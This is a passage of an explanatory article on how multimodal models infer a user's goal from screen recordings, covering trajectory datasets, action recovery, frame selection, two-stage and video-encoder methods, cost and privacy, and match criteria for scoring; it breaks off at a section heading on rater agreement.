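# Inferring a user's goal from a screen recording: what computer-use agents can do, what they get wrong and how they are tested

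## What does it mean to infer a goal from a screen recording?

Inferring a goal from a screen recording means looking at a record of someone using apps or websites and stating, in a sentence, what that person was trying to accomplish. Current systems do this with multimodal models, which are language models that take images or video as well as text. Researchers call the task intent extraction, goal identification or goal understanding, and they use "intent" and "goal" interchangeably. Much of the interest comes from people who build assistants. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who books flights for a holiday. An assistant that understood the goal could suggest a hotel for the same dates and block out the days in the calendar.

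The recording shows a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and fields that a person sees and operates. It is usually a trajectory, which is the steps of a session in order. Each step consists of a screenshot and the action the person took on that screen. For example, an invented dinner booking on a phone has a trajectory of five steps.

| Step | Screen | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front page of a restaurant-booking app | Types "sushi" in the search box |
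| 2 | List of sushi restaurants nearby | Taps the second one, Hana Sushi |
| 3 | Hana Sushi's page, with a calendar | Picks Friday, leaves the party size at two |
| 4 | Free tables on Friday | Taps 7 pm |
| 5 | Booking details | Taps "Reserve" |

A model can describe this session at several levels. It can list the actions, such as typing "sushi", tapping Hana Sushi and picking Friday. It can summarise the events by saying that the user searched for sushi restaurants, opened one and reserved a table. Or it can state the goal: "Book a table for two at a sushi restaurant on Friday at 7 pm." Anyone can check the list and the summary against the screen, but the goal is a claim about what the person had in mind before opening the app, which no screenshot shows.

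Berkovitch and colleagues built this difference into their instructions. They told the people writing goals to imagine having the goal before carrying it out, and to judge which default settings the user would have cared about. For example, the party of two above may be what the user wanted or just the number the app started with. Their prompt asked the models for a numbered description of every step, then one concise task. Other projects describe only the steps. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) have a model write captions such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar", and they note that higher-level labels need a longer run of screenshots.

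### The reverse of computer use

Computer-use agents, which are programs that operate apps on a person's behalf, work in the other direction. The agent gets the goal and has to produce the actions. Chai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PIRA-Bench*, write this as

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid s_t, I, \mathcal{H}_{<t})$$

A computer-use agent chooses each action based on the current screenshot, the user's instruction and the history of earlier screens and actions. Goal inference works in the opposite direction, using the finished history to infer the instruction. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) states the task as the question "what was the user trying to accomplish with this trajectory?"

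The reversal lets researchers reuse instructions and recordings of people carrying them out, which other groups had already collected to train and test agents. Cohen and colleagues use two such collections. Mind2Web has 2,350 demonstrations on websites, averaging 7.3 steps each, and AndroidControl has 15,283 on Android apps, averaging 5.5. The model is given the recording, and its answer has to agree with the original instruction, which serves as the reference description of the goal.

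With the swap, Berkovitch and colleagues also assume that every trajectory fulfils the goal behind it, meaning that its steps accomplish the task. This is not always true, even in the borrowed data. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete all emails from a certain sender when the mailbox held none. The recording then contains no deletion, and nobody could recover the goal from it. Berkovitch and colleagues acknowledge that outside the laboratory people also give up, get interrupted or change their minds halfway.

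### One trajectory, several goals

Even a clean, complete recording is rarely enough to identify the user's goal. The five steps above fit a person who wanted Hana Sushi in particular, but they fit equally well someone who wanted any sushi place that was free on Friday, or someone who wanted any nearby restaurant and happened to think of sushi first. Berkovitch and colleagues also use a sushi booking to make this point, and they attribute most of the ambiguity to uncertainty about how specific the user's wish was.

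Sometimes the goals that fit a recording differ in the reason for a choice. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a traveller may have picked a flight for its price or its departure time, and the click looks the same either way. Berkovitch and colleagues found a real instance in Mind2Web. The instruction was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels, and the only one listed was also the cheapest. Two people who saw the recording without the instruction each wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck.

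The difference would matter to an assistant acting on the answer. If Hana Sushi cancelled, a system that had inferred "any sushi place" could book another sushi restaurant, while one that had inferred "Hana Sushi" would have to look for another evening there. Typing "sushi" instead of the restaurant's name is slight evidence against the most specific reading, and typing anything at all is evidence against the vaguest. When the evidence doesn't settle the goal, Berkovitch and colleagues expect the model to give the one that is most likely under the dataset's own distribution. That is sensible, but a model can reason well and still miss what a particular user wanted. The same ambiguity limits the score that any model or person can reach.

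### Three kinds of input

"Screen recording" covers at least three kinds of data, and published work often runs them together.

Screenshots with an action log, a machine record of clicks, taps and typing, give the most information about the user's actions. Most benchmarks supply both, because they reuse automation datasets in which the actions were recorded automatically. In the Mind2Web experiments of Berkovitch and colleagues, each screenshot came with a line of text naming the element and the operation, plus a red box around the element. A shopping page may have an "Add to Cart" button beside every product, and without the box the model could not identify which one the user had clicked. For Android, the researchers drew the taps and swipes onto the screenshots.

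When a recording contains only screenshots, the model has to infer the user's actions from the differences between consecutive screenshots. Chai and colleagues test models this way, on sequences that average 32 screenshots. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes an assistant that works from screenshots alone over a whole day of computer use. One model looks at ten screenshots at a time and names what the user is working on, and a second model groups those small activities into larger tasks.

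By "screen recording", most people mean continuous video. *FC-MIR* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses video on phones partly because other companies' apps often do not expose structured data about what is on the screen. *UI-JEPA* (Fu, Anantha and colleagues, 2024), an Apple project, also generates a written intent from video. The clips in one of its datasets last about 25 seconds, and the system samples 16 evenly spaced frames from each, or roughly one every 1.5 seconds. The model therefore often receives video as a series of screenshots. Because the sampling does not depend on when the user acted, a quick tap can fall between two frames.

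Cohen and colleagues rank the inputs by how much context they give, from text descriptions of the actions alone, to full screenshots with actions, to complete video. The ranking is fair for visual context, but a plain video gives less information about the actions themselves than a log does, and recovering them can be a substantial task in itself. *AutoCue* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with software tutorials that lack any record of input. It infers the mouse and keyboard actions from changes between frames, the narrator's words and the software's official documentation.

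Shaikh and colleagues measured how much a log of clicks and keystrokes helps a model describe what a user is doing. One of them recorded three ten-minute sessions on a personal computer, and two of them wrote 354 descriptions of the actions as a reference. A model then captioned the sessions with and without the log, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored the captions from 0 to 1 for similarity to the reference. Adding the log to the screenshots raised the mean score from 0.60 to 0.70. In side-by-side comparisons by two of the researchers, the win rate rose from 49.6% to 85.8%. The researchers attribute the gain to brief keyboard actions, such as a single terminal command or a switch of window, which are hard to see in screenshots.

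The sample is small, and it tests descriptions of actions, which are one level below goals. A model that misses a keystroke can still infer the goal if later screens make it clear. The comparison may also slightly overstate how well a model does with screenshots alone, since the version without the log still used the timing of clicks and keys to decide which frames to keep. When the researchers gave the model ordinary frames in short segments, without using that timing, the score was 0.57. Results from benchmarks that include logs therefore don't reliably predict how a model would do with a plain video.

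### Past, present and next

Systems that watch a screen also differ in whether they infer what the user did in a finished task, what the user is doing now, or what the user will want next. In the booking example, a model that has seen all five steps can infer that the user reserved a table. After step 3, it can infer only that the user is looking at Hana Sushi for Friday, perhaps to book and perhaps just to see whether there is room. The user might next want to get directions, add a calendar entry or message a friend, but none of these is on the screen.

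Chai and colleagues also use a restaurant example to distinguish present goals from future ones. Two friends chat about a meal at the weekend, and the assistant proposes booking a table at the place they mention. "Book a table" is then a proactive suggestion, an offer that the user did not ask for. If the recording had shown the booking app, the same words would have described a task already under way. Chai and colleagues describe the aim of *FC-MIR* as identifying tasks already under way, but in that paper Yang and colleagues ask their models first to summarise the user's intent and then to suggest what to do or search for next.

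Knowing a user's earlier tasks helps with guessing the next one. In *Small models, big results*, a Google blog post about the paper of the same name, Cohen and Halpern (2026) imagine a user who has searched for music festivals across Europe and is now looking at flights to London. An assistant could offer to find festivals in London on the travel dates. The right suggestion also depends on the user. In *PIRA-Bench*, the same housing search should lead the model to suggest a premium purchase to a wealthy user and an affordable rental to a student, so the model receives a profile of the user along with the recording.

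Predicting what someone will do also differs from predicting what help they would welcome. Shaikh and colleagues define next-action prediction as forecasting a user's coming actions from the recent ones. A user who has snoozed the alarm three times will probably snooze it again, but is unlikely to want an assistant's help with that. These predictions can be checked against what the user does next, so they don't need a written reference. Accurate prediction is also hard. The researchers trained a model called LongNAP on a month of phone use from 20 people, and in March 2026 they reported that 17.1% of its predicted sequences scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to what the user did. That figure isn't comparable to a score for naming the goal of a finished task, where the evidence is already in the recording.

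Some recent work separates what a user is doing from what they intend. *SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) goes through raw screen video in alternating passes, one labelling the activity and one the intent. *GUIDE* (2026), a benchmark built on video of open-ended software use, scores models separately on the user's behavioural state, intent and need for help.

### Plan recognition and Lumière

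Computer scientists were working on this problem, which they called plan recognition, long before models could read a screen. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, treated it as the inverse of making a plan, as researchers now do for computer use. Kautz concentrated on "keyhole" recognition, in which the person watched is not trying to make the purpose clear. (A recording made to teach an agent is closer to the opposite case, "intended" recognition.) The method needed a complete list, written in advance, of the ways to reach each goal. Suppose the list gives only two reasons to get a gun, hunting and robbing a bank. When someone gets a gun, the system infers that one of the two is under way. If the person then goes to a bank, it infers robbery, because one plan to rob the bank explains both actions more simply than separate plans to hunt and to cash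 a cheque.

That conclusion doesn't account for how rare bank robberies are. Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, instead built a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, over the candidate plans and chose the most probable, so a common plan could rank above an equally simple but unusual one. Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, first published in 1999, also treated missing actions as evidence, so a plan became less likely the longer one of its expected steps failed to appear. Lesh and Etzioni (1995) applied plan recognition to people typing Unix commands. Their program started with 249 types of goal and removed those that were inconsistent with the commands. It assumed that users never type irrelevant commands, so if a user moved into a folder of papers, it ruled out the goal of finding a free printer.

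Microsoft's Lumière project brought the idea to office software. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that estimated how likely a user was to have each of some 40 problems. The prototype had no access to the screen image, so the Excel team had to build a special version of the program that reported menu visits, selections and some mouse and keyboard actions. The prototype based its estimates on these reports. It offered unrequested help only when the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold, which the user could adjust. In 1997, Microsoft shipped a simpler version as the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office.

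Before building it, the researchers tested how well people could infer a user's goal. Experts in a separate room watched users' screens, including the mouse and the typing, and sent advice without knowing the tasks. They could identify goals, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes they were confused for a while first. Unexpectedly, users often took bad advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned, which convinced the experts that they had guessed right.

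Unlike all these systems, current models write the goal as free text. Nobody has to list the possible goals beforehand, and the answer can include details such as the day, the hour and the number of guests. But a free-text answer doesn't come with a set of alternatives. Lumière ranked its 40 or so problems by probability, so a designer could see when two were nearly tied, whereas a single sentence about a sushi booking doesn't show which other goals fit. Free text is also harder to mark, because an answer can't simply be checked against the right entry in a fixed list. Two sentences can describe the same goal in different words, or nearly the same goal with one detail changed.

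## How does a model turn a recording into a stated goal?

Most systems first work out what the user did on each screen, then reduce the recording to a size a model can process, and finally have one or more models write the goal. Some designers skip the first step and let the model infer the clicks from the pictures while it works on the goal.

### Recovering the user's actions

When a recording comes with an action log, most of this work is already done, but the log can be incomplete or ambiguous. In Mind2Web, Berkovitch and colleagues found that some element descriptions were empty and others matched several elements on the same page, which was one reason they used red boxes. AndroidControl gives only the coordinates of each tap, so Cohen and colleagues used them to find the element's name in the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen.

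Adding more marks to a screenshot doesn't always help. Berkovitch and colleagues also outlined every element that a detector had found on the Android screenshots, but the outlines covered important information and confused the models. A "Task Complete" label that came with the data confused them too, so the researchers removed both.

A plain video has no log of the user's actions, so a program has to find them in the pixels. Chen, Swearngin and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Replayable Interactions from Videos of Mobile App Usage*, did this for phone recordings so that another phone could replay the actions. Their system compares each frame with the next, using a simplified description of the shapes on the screen. A run of similar frames means the screen is at rest, and a sudden drop in similarity marks an action. The system classifies the action with simple rules. If the text on the screen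 includes the rows of a keyboard, the user is typing. If at least three pieces of text move in the same direction, the user is swiping. Anything else counts as a tap, because taps made up 91.7% of the actions in Rico, a large collection of Android sessions.

For a tap, the system also has to work out where the user tapped. If the title of the new screen matches an item on the old one, the system treats that item as the one tapped. In the booking example, a page titled "Hana Sushi" would match "Hana Sushi" in the list of restaurants. If nothing matches, a neural network searches eight frames for visual feedback, such as a ripple spreading from the finger or a button changing colour, and produces a map of likely tap points.

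The researchers tested the system on recordings of 64 popular apps, each in an iOS and an Android version, with 1,052 actions in total. It found 84.7% of the resting screens on iOS and 72.0% on Android, and it correctly classified 87.6% of the actions on iOS and 89.3% on Android. Locating taps was much harder. The system got 69.1% right on Rico, the dataset that had supplied the network's training data, but only 56.2% on the newer Android recordings and 41.4% on iOS, where the visual feedback was often subtler. It could miss a change as small as a checkmark beside a list item, and it could mistake advertisements and loading animations for actions. It could also confuse a tap with a swipe, because tapping the next tab could slide the whole screen sideways.

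Later systems replace the hand-written rules with an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that caused a change on the screen. *Watch and Learn* (2025) uses a model that takes two consecutive screens and outputs one of six actions, with coordinates for a click and the text for typing. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) turns raw clips into a timed list of clicks, drags, scrolls and typing. It fine-tunes (trains further) an existing model with 7 billion parameters on videos with synchronised logs, then runs it on web tutorials that have no logs. Both projects recover actions to train computer-use agents, but a system that infers goals from video faces the same problem.

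General-purpose models can now recover many actions without special training. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested eight families of models on 1,550 pairs of desktop screenshots, taken just before and just after an action, without telling the models the user's task. It scored their answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. In July 2026 the best F1 was 0.96 for recognising clicks and 0.76 for drags. When the models recognised a drag, they usually located it well.

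Those scores are probably higher than a model would reach on an ordinary recording, because human reviewers kept only pairs of frames that pointed to a single action. Some actions barely change the screen. Pillai and colleagues point out that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ by one character in the title bar.

Inferring a goal also requires knowing what the user tapped or typed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GUITrans2Act*, counted a description of a step as correct only if the action, the element and any text were all right. On single-step tests from one Android dataset, the best general model, Doubao-Seed-2.0, scored 42.4%. It scored 16.6% on a dataset of tasks that move between apps. Teach VLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned for the job, scored 58.8% and 43.0%. Their scoring matches words, so it will have rejected some correct answers that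 were worded unusually. It also penalised GPT-4o for free-form answers that their parser couldn't handle. Even so, a system that infers goals from actions recovered this way has to cope with many mistakes in those actions.

### Reducing the input

A recording contains far more images than a model needs. According to the *T2T Technical Report* (2026), on turning video tutorials into training data, feeding whole videos into a model takes too much computation and exceeds the limits on input length.

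Even a single screenshot can be too large. The screenshots in Mind2Web show the full length of each web page. Their median height is 4,200 pixels, and a fifth are taller than 7,000. Berkovitch and colleagues found in early tests that the oversized images made the models perform worse, so they cropped each one to a region that included the clicked element. Cohen and colleagues did the same with a fixed crop of 1280 by 768 pixels. Cropping this way works only if the system knows where the user clicked, and it can remove things the user looked at elsewhere on the page.

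With video, the main task is choosing frames. In FC-MIR, the phone system from December 2025, Yang and colleagues first discard blurred frames. Blurred images have few sharp edges, so they apply an edge-detecting filter, the Laplacian, and drop any frame in which the variance of the result is below 100. They then look for near-duplicates using two measures. A perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image's coarse pattern, allows a quick comparison of whole frames. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, so that a change in one part of a busy screen still counts. The system keeps the last frame from each run of similar frames.

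The system handles scrolling differently because each frame in a scroll is partly new. It crops out the bars at the top and bottom of the screen, matches distinctive points between neighbouring frames, and uses the median vertical shift of those points to join the frames into one long image. If the user of the booking app scrolled through 30 sushi restaurants, the model would get the list as one image instead of a dozen overlapping ones.

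Yang and colleagues built two datasets of recordings from Chinese apps to test this. Agent-I has 260 tasks that an automated agent carried out, and Person-I has 50 scenarios from real use. On 20 of the Person-I recordings, they compared several ways of preparing the input for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small 2-billion-parameter model. They scored its summaries against a reference with ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, and SBERT, which compares the meaning of sentences by converting them into vectors.

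| Input | Share of video input kept | ROUGE-1 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly sampled video | 100% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Selected frames | 57% | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Selected frames, stitched | 44% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Last frame only | 5% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

With only 20 recordings, the top three rows are too close to rank. The results suggest that a system can drop about half the input without lowering its scores much, and that the last frame alone isn't enough. When the researchers kept only 30% of the input, ROUGE-1 fell to 0.48 and SBERT to 0.74. Reducing the image width from 512 to 384 pixels made the model 25% faster and usually lowered each score by a few hundredths.

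They also had four experts rate summaries of 30 recordings by a larger model, Doubao-1.5-vision-pro. Its lowest average rating was 90% of the maximum, for whether the inferred intent was reasonable, and its highest was 98%, for following the required format. The researchers had picked these recordings for quality, and most of the criteria concern the account of what the user did, so the ratings don't show that the model identified the exact goal in 90% of recordings.

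Choosing frames matters more when the model has to list every step. Zhang and colleagues measure how much the screen changed by adding up the pixel-by-pixel colour differences between consecutive frames. After smoothing these totals over time, they keep the last stable frame before each change and the first frame of the change. A small language model then discards changes that look like loading or animation. Teach VLM's F1 for listing the steps in a set of Chinese app recordings was 55.6% with these frames and 19.4% with ordinary video frames. With the ordinary frames, about four in five of the steps it listed matched nothing the user had done. The model had learned to describe each change between frames, so extra frames led it to invent extra steps. A one-sentence goal is less sensitive to extra frames, which may be why FC-MIR's scores barely moved.

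Two other 2026 projects try to avoid choosing the wrong frames. The system in the *T2T Technical Report* gives more weight to local changes than to changes of the whole screen when it looks for actions, then takes frames from before and after each action, once the screen has settled. It avoids the exact moment of a click because the mouse pointer would be on the target, and a model could learn to find the pointer instead of understanding the screen. *Bridging VideoQA and Video-Guided Agentic Tasks via Generalized Keyframe Extraction* adds a check after selection, in which the model rates from 1 to 3 how well the chosen frames follow on from each other. The model must give a 1 or a 2 if it would have to guess at a major action between two frames, and either score calls for adding more frames.

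### One prompt for the whole session

The simplest way to infer the user's goal is to give one model all the screenshots and actions in a single prompt. The prompt usually asks for chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Cohen and colleagues have the model consider, at each step, what the screen shows, what the user did, why the user might have done it, and which details matter, such as dates and quantities. The model then combines these into one sentence that starts with a verb.

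For the booking, the model might note at step 1 that the user wants sushi and at step 3 that Friday matters, and then write "Book a table for two at a sushi restaurant on Friday at 7 pm." No training is necessary, so developers can use any model with a large enough input limit. When Berkovitch and colleagues added one worked example to the input, the results got worse, probably because the example lengthened an already long input and didn't resemble the session in question.

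Cohen and colleagues found that large models handle this design well but that small ones struggle to write good notes covering the whole session. Long sessions may not fit in a model's input. For Qwen2 VL 7B, one of their two small models, they had to drop random frames from long sessions, and they shrank the Android screenshots to a quarter of their width and height. Dropping a random frame could remove the only screen that shows the day of the booking.

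### End-to-end fine-tuning

Developers can also train a model to state the goal directly from the recording. The training examples come from the borrowed automation datasets, with the recording as input and the original instruction as the target. Cohen and colleagues used 900 training examples from Mind2Web and 5,000 from AndroidControl. The trained models write no notes, so their answers average about 20 tokens (the pieces of text or image that a model processes).

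A model trained this way also learns to add things that never happened on screen if its training targets regularly mention them. AndroidControl's instructions imitate real requests, and some contain remarks that no recording could show, such as "I'm hungry" before an order for pizza. Cohen and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove such remarks, but people who then checked 100 of the cleaned instructions still changed about 30% of them. The small models also tended to leave details out, as they did with the single prompt.

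Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B with rewards, using GRPO, in which a model writes several answers and learns from how their scores compare. They trained it on 200 Agent-I recordings and tested it on 60 from apps that weren't in the training set. ROUGE-1 rose from 0.38 to 0.48, while SBERT rose only from 0.825 to 0.862. The larger gain in word overlap suggests that much of what the model learned was the references' phrasing.

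### Google's two-stage method

Cohen and colleagues designed their method to help small models with both problems. In the first stage, a model summarises each step separately. Each call covers a short stretch of the session, so the model doesn't have to keep track of everything at once. In the second stage, another model reads all the summaries, without the screenshots, and writes the goal. The researchers fine-tune the second model but only prompt the first, because no dataset has reference summaries of single steps.

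One screenshot may not show what an action did, so the first-stage model also receives the steps immediately before and after the step it is summarising. When it summarises step 4 of the booking, the tap on "7 pm", it can use the booking details in step 5 to confirm that the tap selected a time.

When the researchers asked the model for concise summaries, it left out crucial details. Asking for everything, including the user's intent, led it to speculate too much, and its guesses at different steps could contradict each other. They settled on separate fields for the screen context and the user's actions. For step 3 of the booking, the first field might list Hana Sushi, the calendar and a party size of two, and the second might record that the user picked Friday.

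The model still speculated, so the researchers added a third field, labelled "speculative intent", to hold its guesses. They discard this field before the second stage. If the model wrote there that the user is planning a date, for example, that guess would not reach the model that states the goal.

The last choice is how to train the second-stage model. In early trials, it made up details that were in none of the summaries. The researchers traced this to the training targets, which were the full original instructions. The summaries sometimes missed part of an instruction, so the model learned to add details of its own. For example, if the summaries of the booking never mention the party size but the target says "a table for two", the model can match the target only by guessing the number. Cohen and colleagues therefore had a large language model remove from each target any fact that the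 summaries lacked. In this case, the target would become "Book a table at a sushi restaurant on Friday at 7 pm."

This makes the second-stage model more cautious, but it also can't recover details that the first stage misses. If the summaries omit the party size, the stated goal will too, even though the number was on the screen. In tests on website tasks, a small model using this method scored slightly higher than a much larger model using a single prompt.

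SummAct, which Guanhua Zhang and other researchers presented in 2025, also works in two stages but uses no images. According to Cohen and colleagues, the system receives a short text about each element the user touched and what the user did with it. One model condenses these texts into a few sub-goals, and a second, fine-tuned model turns the sub-goals into the final goal. Text takes much less computation to process than screenshots, and the method needs fewer model calls. But the system gets no information about the rest of the screen. Its input would show that the user tapped "Hana Sushi", but not which other restaurants were on the list or whether Hana Sushi was the only one with a free table. SummAct's developers also had to alter the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each piece of the input gets, and this isn't possible with every model. Cohen and colleagues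 couldn't compare the two systems on equal terms because SummAct's code was released shortly before their deadline and didn't include the full prompts.

### Cost, delay and privacy

Cohen and colleagues estimated cost and delay from published prices and speeds as of June 2025, rather than measuring them. The cost in dollars of stating the goals of a million sessions is

$$0.1 \times \text{input tokens} + 0.4 \times \text{output tokens}$$

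where the token counts are for one session. Each model call takes about $0.2 + n/550$ seconds, where $n$ is the number of output tokens.

| Design, on a small model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per million sessions | Delay after the last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end fine-tuning | 1,839 | 20 | $192 | 0.24 s |
| One prompt | 1,961 | 127 | $247 | 0.43 s |
| Two stages | 2,103 | 622 | $459 | 0.6 s |
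| Two stages, faster version | 2,009 | 514 | $407 | 0.24 s |

The two-stage method has only a short delay because the system can summarise most steps during the session. In the faster version, the second-stage model receives the last screen directly instead of waiting for its summary, and Cohen and colleagues report no loss of quality.

The $459 comes from applying the formula to the token counts. Cohen and colleagues list $600, which doesn't follow from either. Their input token count also looks too low. It is only 264 higher than for end-to-end fine-tuning, although the first stage processes most screenshots three times, once for their own step and once for each neighbour. So the true cost is probably higher than $459, but still well below that of a large model, since Gemini 1.5 Pro cost more than 30 times as much per token as Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, the small Google model in the study.

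The researchers used small models mainly because such models could run on the user's own phone or in the browser. A screen recording can include private messages, bank balances and medical appointments, and processing it on the device avoids sending all of that to a company's servers. Cohen and colleagues say only that this reduces some of the privacy risks, which is fair, because the summaries are still a record of what the person did.

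Both small models in the Google study may be too large to run on a phone. They have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Fu and colleagues put the practical limit for an advanced phone at about 3 billion in 2024. The estimates of cost and delay come from models running in data centres, so they don't show how long a phone would take or how much battery it would use.

### UI-JEPA and unlabelled video

The designs described so far all rely on a model that can already interpret screenshots. With UI-JEPA, Fu and colleagues instead adapt a video encoder to screen recordings and connect it to a small language model. The encoder converts video into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the video's content. The first part of the training doesn't need recordings with written goals, which are expensive to collect.

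In that part, the researchers hide portions of a video and train the system to predict the missing content from the rest. One encoder processes the visible portions. A second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, processes the whole video, and a third network tries to predict the second encoder's embeddings for the hidden portions. Because the system predicts embeddings instead of pixels, it doesn't have to reproduce every icon and letter.

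Earlier video models of this kind were trained with patches of the picture hidden. Fu and colleagues also hide entire frames, so that the encoder has to learn how one screen leads to another. For example, if it is given the list of restaurants and the page of free tables, it has to predict something like the restaurant's own page in between. They don't flip or crop the training images, though this is common practice, because a phone screen has a fixed orientation and its edges often contain important information.

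The second part of the training does need written goals. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a connecting layer and small add-on modules in Microsoft's Phi-3, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Phi-3 then writes the goal from the video's embeddings. The full system has 4.4 billion parameters.

Fu and colleagues made two datasets to test it. "Intent in the Wild" has about 1,700 videos in 219 categories of goal. They recorded these by hand and labelled them with descriptions that leave out names and other details. "Intent in the Tame" has 914 videos in 10 categories, such as editing a contact. A program produced these by following random paths through iOS apps until it completed the task. Their labels include the details. For each dataset, one test used categories that also appeared in training, and a harder one used categories that didn't.

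The table gives the average of SBERT and three versions of ROUGE, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 2024.

| Test | UI-JEPA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild, familiar categories | 64.5 | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Wild, new categories | 52.2 | 60.4 | 58.2 |
| Tame, familiar categories | 71.6 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| Tame, familiar, with text from the last frame | 82.0 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Tame, new categories | 38.1 | 56.3 | 53.7 |

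UI-JEPA matched or beat the two large models on familiar categories but fell well behind on new ones. The average score favours a model that has learned the wording of the labels, because three of its four metrics measure word overlap. On SBERT, the metric that compares meaning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead in every row except the one with added text. It led by 81.4 to 73.3 on the familiar "Tame" categories. Claude had no training on the labels, so some of its lower scores probably reflect different phrasing.

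The added text in the fourth row comes from character recognition on the final frame. The encoder captures the general nature of a task but misses much of the detail, and it receives only 16 frames, each shrunk to 384 by 384 pixels. The text didn't help with new categories, where UI-JEPA's score fell to 35.0. The system's main advantage is that it needs little computation. On "Intent in the Wild", Fu and colleagues report that it used about a fiftieth of the computation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with less than a sixth of the delay. That would suit an assistant that handles a fixed set of common tasks, but a phone owner can install a new app at any time, and its tasks may fall outside that set.

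### Designs from 2026

Recent systems still describe the screen first and infer the goal afterwards. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for phone sessions that contain several tasks. A vision model, Qwen-VL-Max, receives the screens before and after each action, with the touched area highlighted. It writes one line in a fixed form that names the app, the action and its purpose. A fine-tuned text model then uses these lines to divide the session into tasks and infer the goal of each.

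The test data came from the ordinary phone use of 90 people in 2024. When the software detected a switch between apps, they wrote a short statement of what they were doing. The reference descriptions are therefore unusual in being the users' own accounts of their goals, whereas Mind2Web uses instructions that people carried out for a dataset. The researchers scored the models' answers by how close they were in meaning to the users' statements, with 1 as the maximum. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B raised its score from 0.24 to 0.49 on people whose earlier sessions were in the training data. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.32, but all the commercial models tested were old by the time the results came out.

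Yan and colleagues ask for a purpose at every step, a kind of guess that Cohen and colleagues discard. A purpose can help the second model group actions into tasks, but a wrong one becomes part of the input from which that model infers the goal. The design also sacrifices some privacy because the researchers accessed their vision models over the internet, so the screenshots left the device even though the text model is small.

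*Deep Personalization* (2026), from November, describes a desktop assistant that decides when to offer help. The assistant also uses two stages but divides the work differently. In the first stage, a model receives a few timestamped frames, with near-duplicates removed, and sometimes a note about what happened just before. It writes two to four sentences on what is happening and states the user's immediate intent. Its instructions are to cite visible evidence and not to consider whether the user needs help. The timestamps let the model judge whether the user is making progress or repeating a failed approach, which screenshots without timestamps may not show. If the user clearly has several goals at once, the model can return a list instead of a single sentence.

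## When does a stated goal count as correct?

A model's answer rarely repeats the reference description word for word, so someone has to decide whether the two describe the same goal. Berkovitch and colleagues first published a procedure for this in 2024. A human rater looks at the recording and both descriptions, then answers four yes-or-no questions, two on whether the recording fulfils each description and two on whether each description satisfies the other.

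### Fulfilment, satisfaction and match

A recording fulfils a goal of getting something done, such as buying an item or changing a setting, if the steps complete it. It fulfils a goal of finding something out if the information appears on the screen, even if other information appears with it. The dinner booking fulfils "Book a table at Hana Sushi". It also fulfils "Find out when Hana Sushi has free tables on Friday", although few people would call that the user's goal. Checking fulfilment can therefore rule out a wrong answer, but it isn't enough to show that an answer is correct.

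Satisfaction concerns two goals. Task A satisfies task B if every reasonable trajectory that fulfils A also fulfils B. If $F(A)$ is the set of reasonable trajectories that fulfil A on a given website or app, the definition amounts to

$$A \text{ satisfies } B \iff F(A) \subseteq F(B)$$

Two task descriptions match if completing either task also completes the other, and they match partially if this holds in only one direction. For example, anyone who buys a ticket for the earliest train to Edinburgh has also bought a train ticket to Edinburgh, but someone who buys any train ticket there may not have chosen the earliest train. A model gets a partial match if it leaves out "earliest" when the reference includes it, or adds "earliest" when the reference lacks it, so the label alone doesn't show whether the answer was too vague or too specific.

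Whether two descriptions match can depend on the website, so raters need the recording as well as the descriptions. In an example from Berkovitch and colleagues, the goal in one description is a large dining table and in the other a table that seats 10 to 12. These match if the site classes tables of that size as large. If the site also classed an eight-seat table as large, someone could choose that table and fulfil only the first description, so the match would be partial.

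Berkovitch and colleagues also told raters to assume that the user is proficient and knows roughly how the site works. Raters also assume that the layout, input fields and default values stay the same between visits, but that content such as products and search results can change. They ignore navigation directions, the app's name and differences in wording. They accept "in two hours" in place of a clock time if the recording shows the current time.

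The hardest rule follows from the assumption that content changes. The researchers told raters that descriptions such as "Reserve a Chevrolet Colorado truck" and "Reserve a truck" usually don't satisfy each other, even though by the definition the specific task satisfies the general one. Their reasons were that the user may not know which trucks the site has, and that the general request could lead to a different truck on another day. In the dinner example, suppose the reference is "Book a table at a sushi restaurant" and the model answers "Book a table at Hana Sushi". This is a partial match under the definition but would usually be no match under the rule for raters.

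These descriptions aren't full matches under either reading, so the share of full matches is more dependable than the split between partial matches and non-matches. Even full matches can involve a guess about what the user knew. Berkovitch and colleagues allow "find out when the next NBA game is" to match a request for the time of one particular game, if the user could reasonably have known that this game was next. They acknowledge that this decision is partly subjective.

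### Do raters agree?

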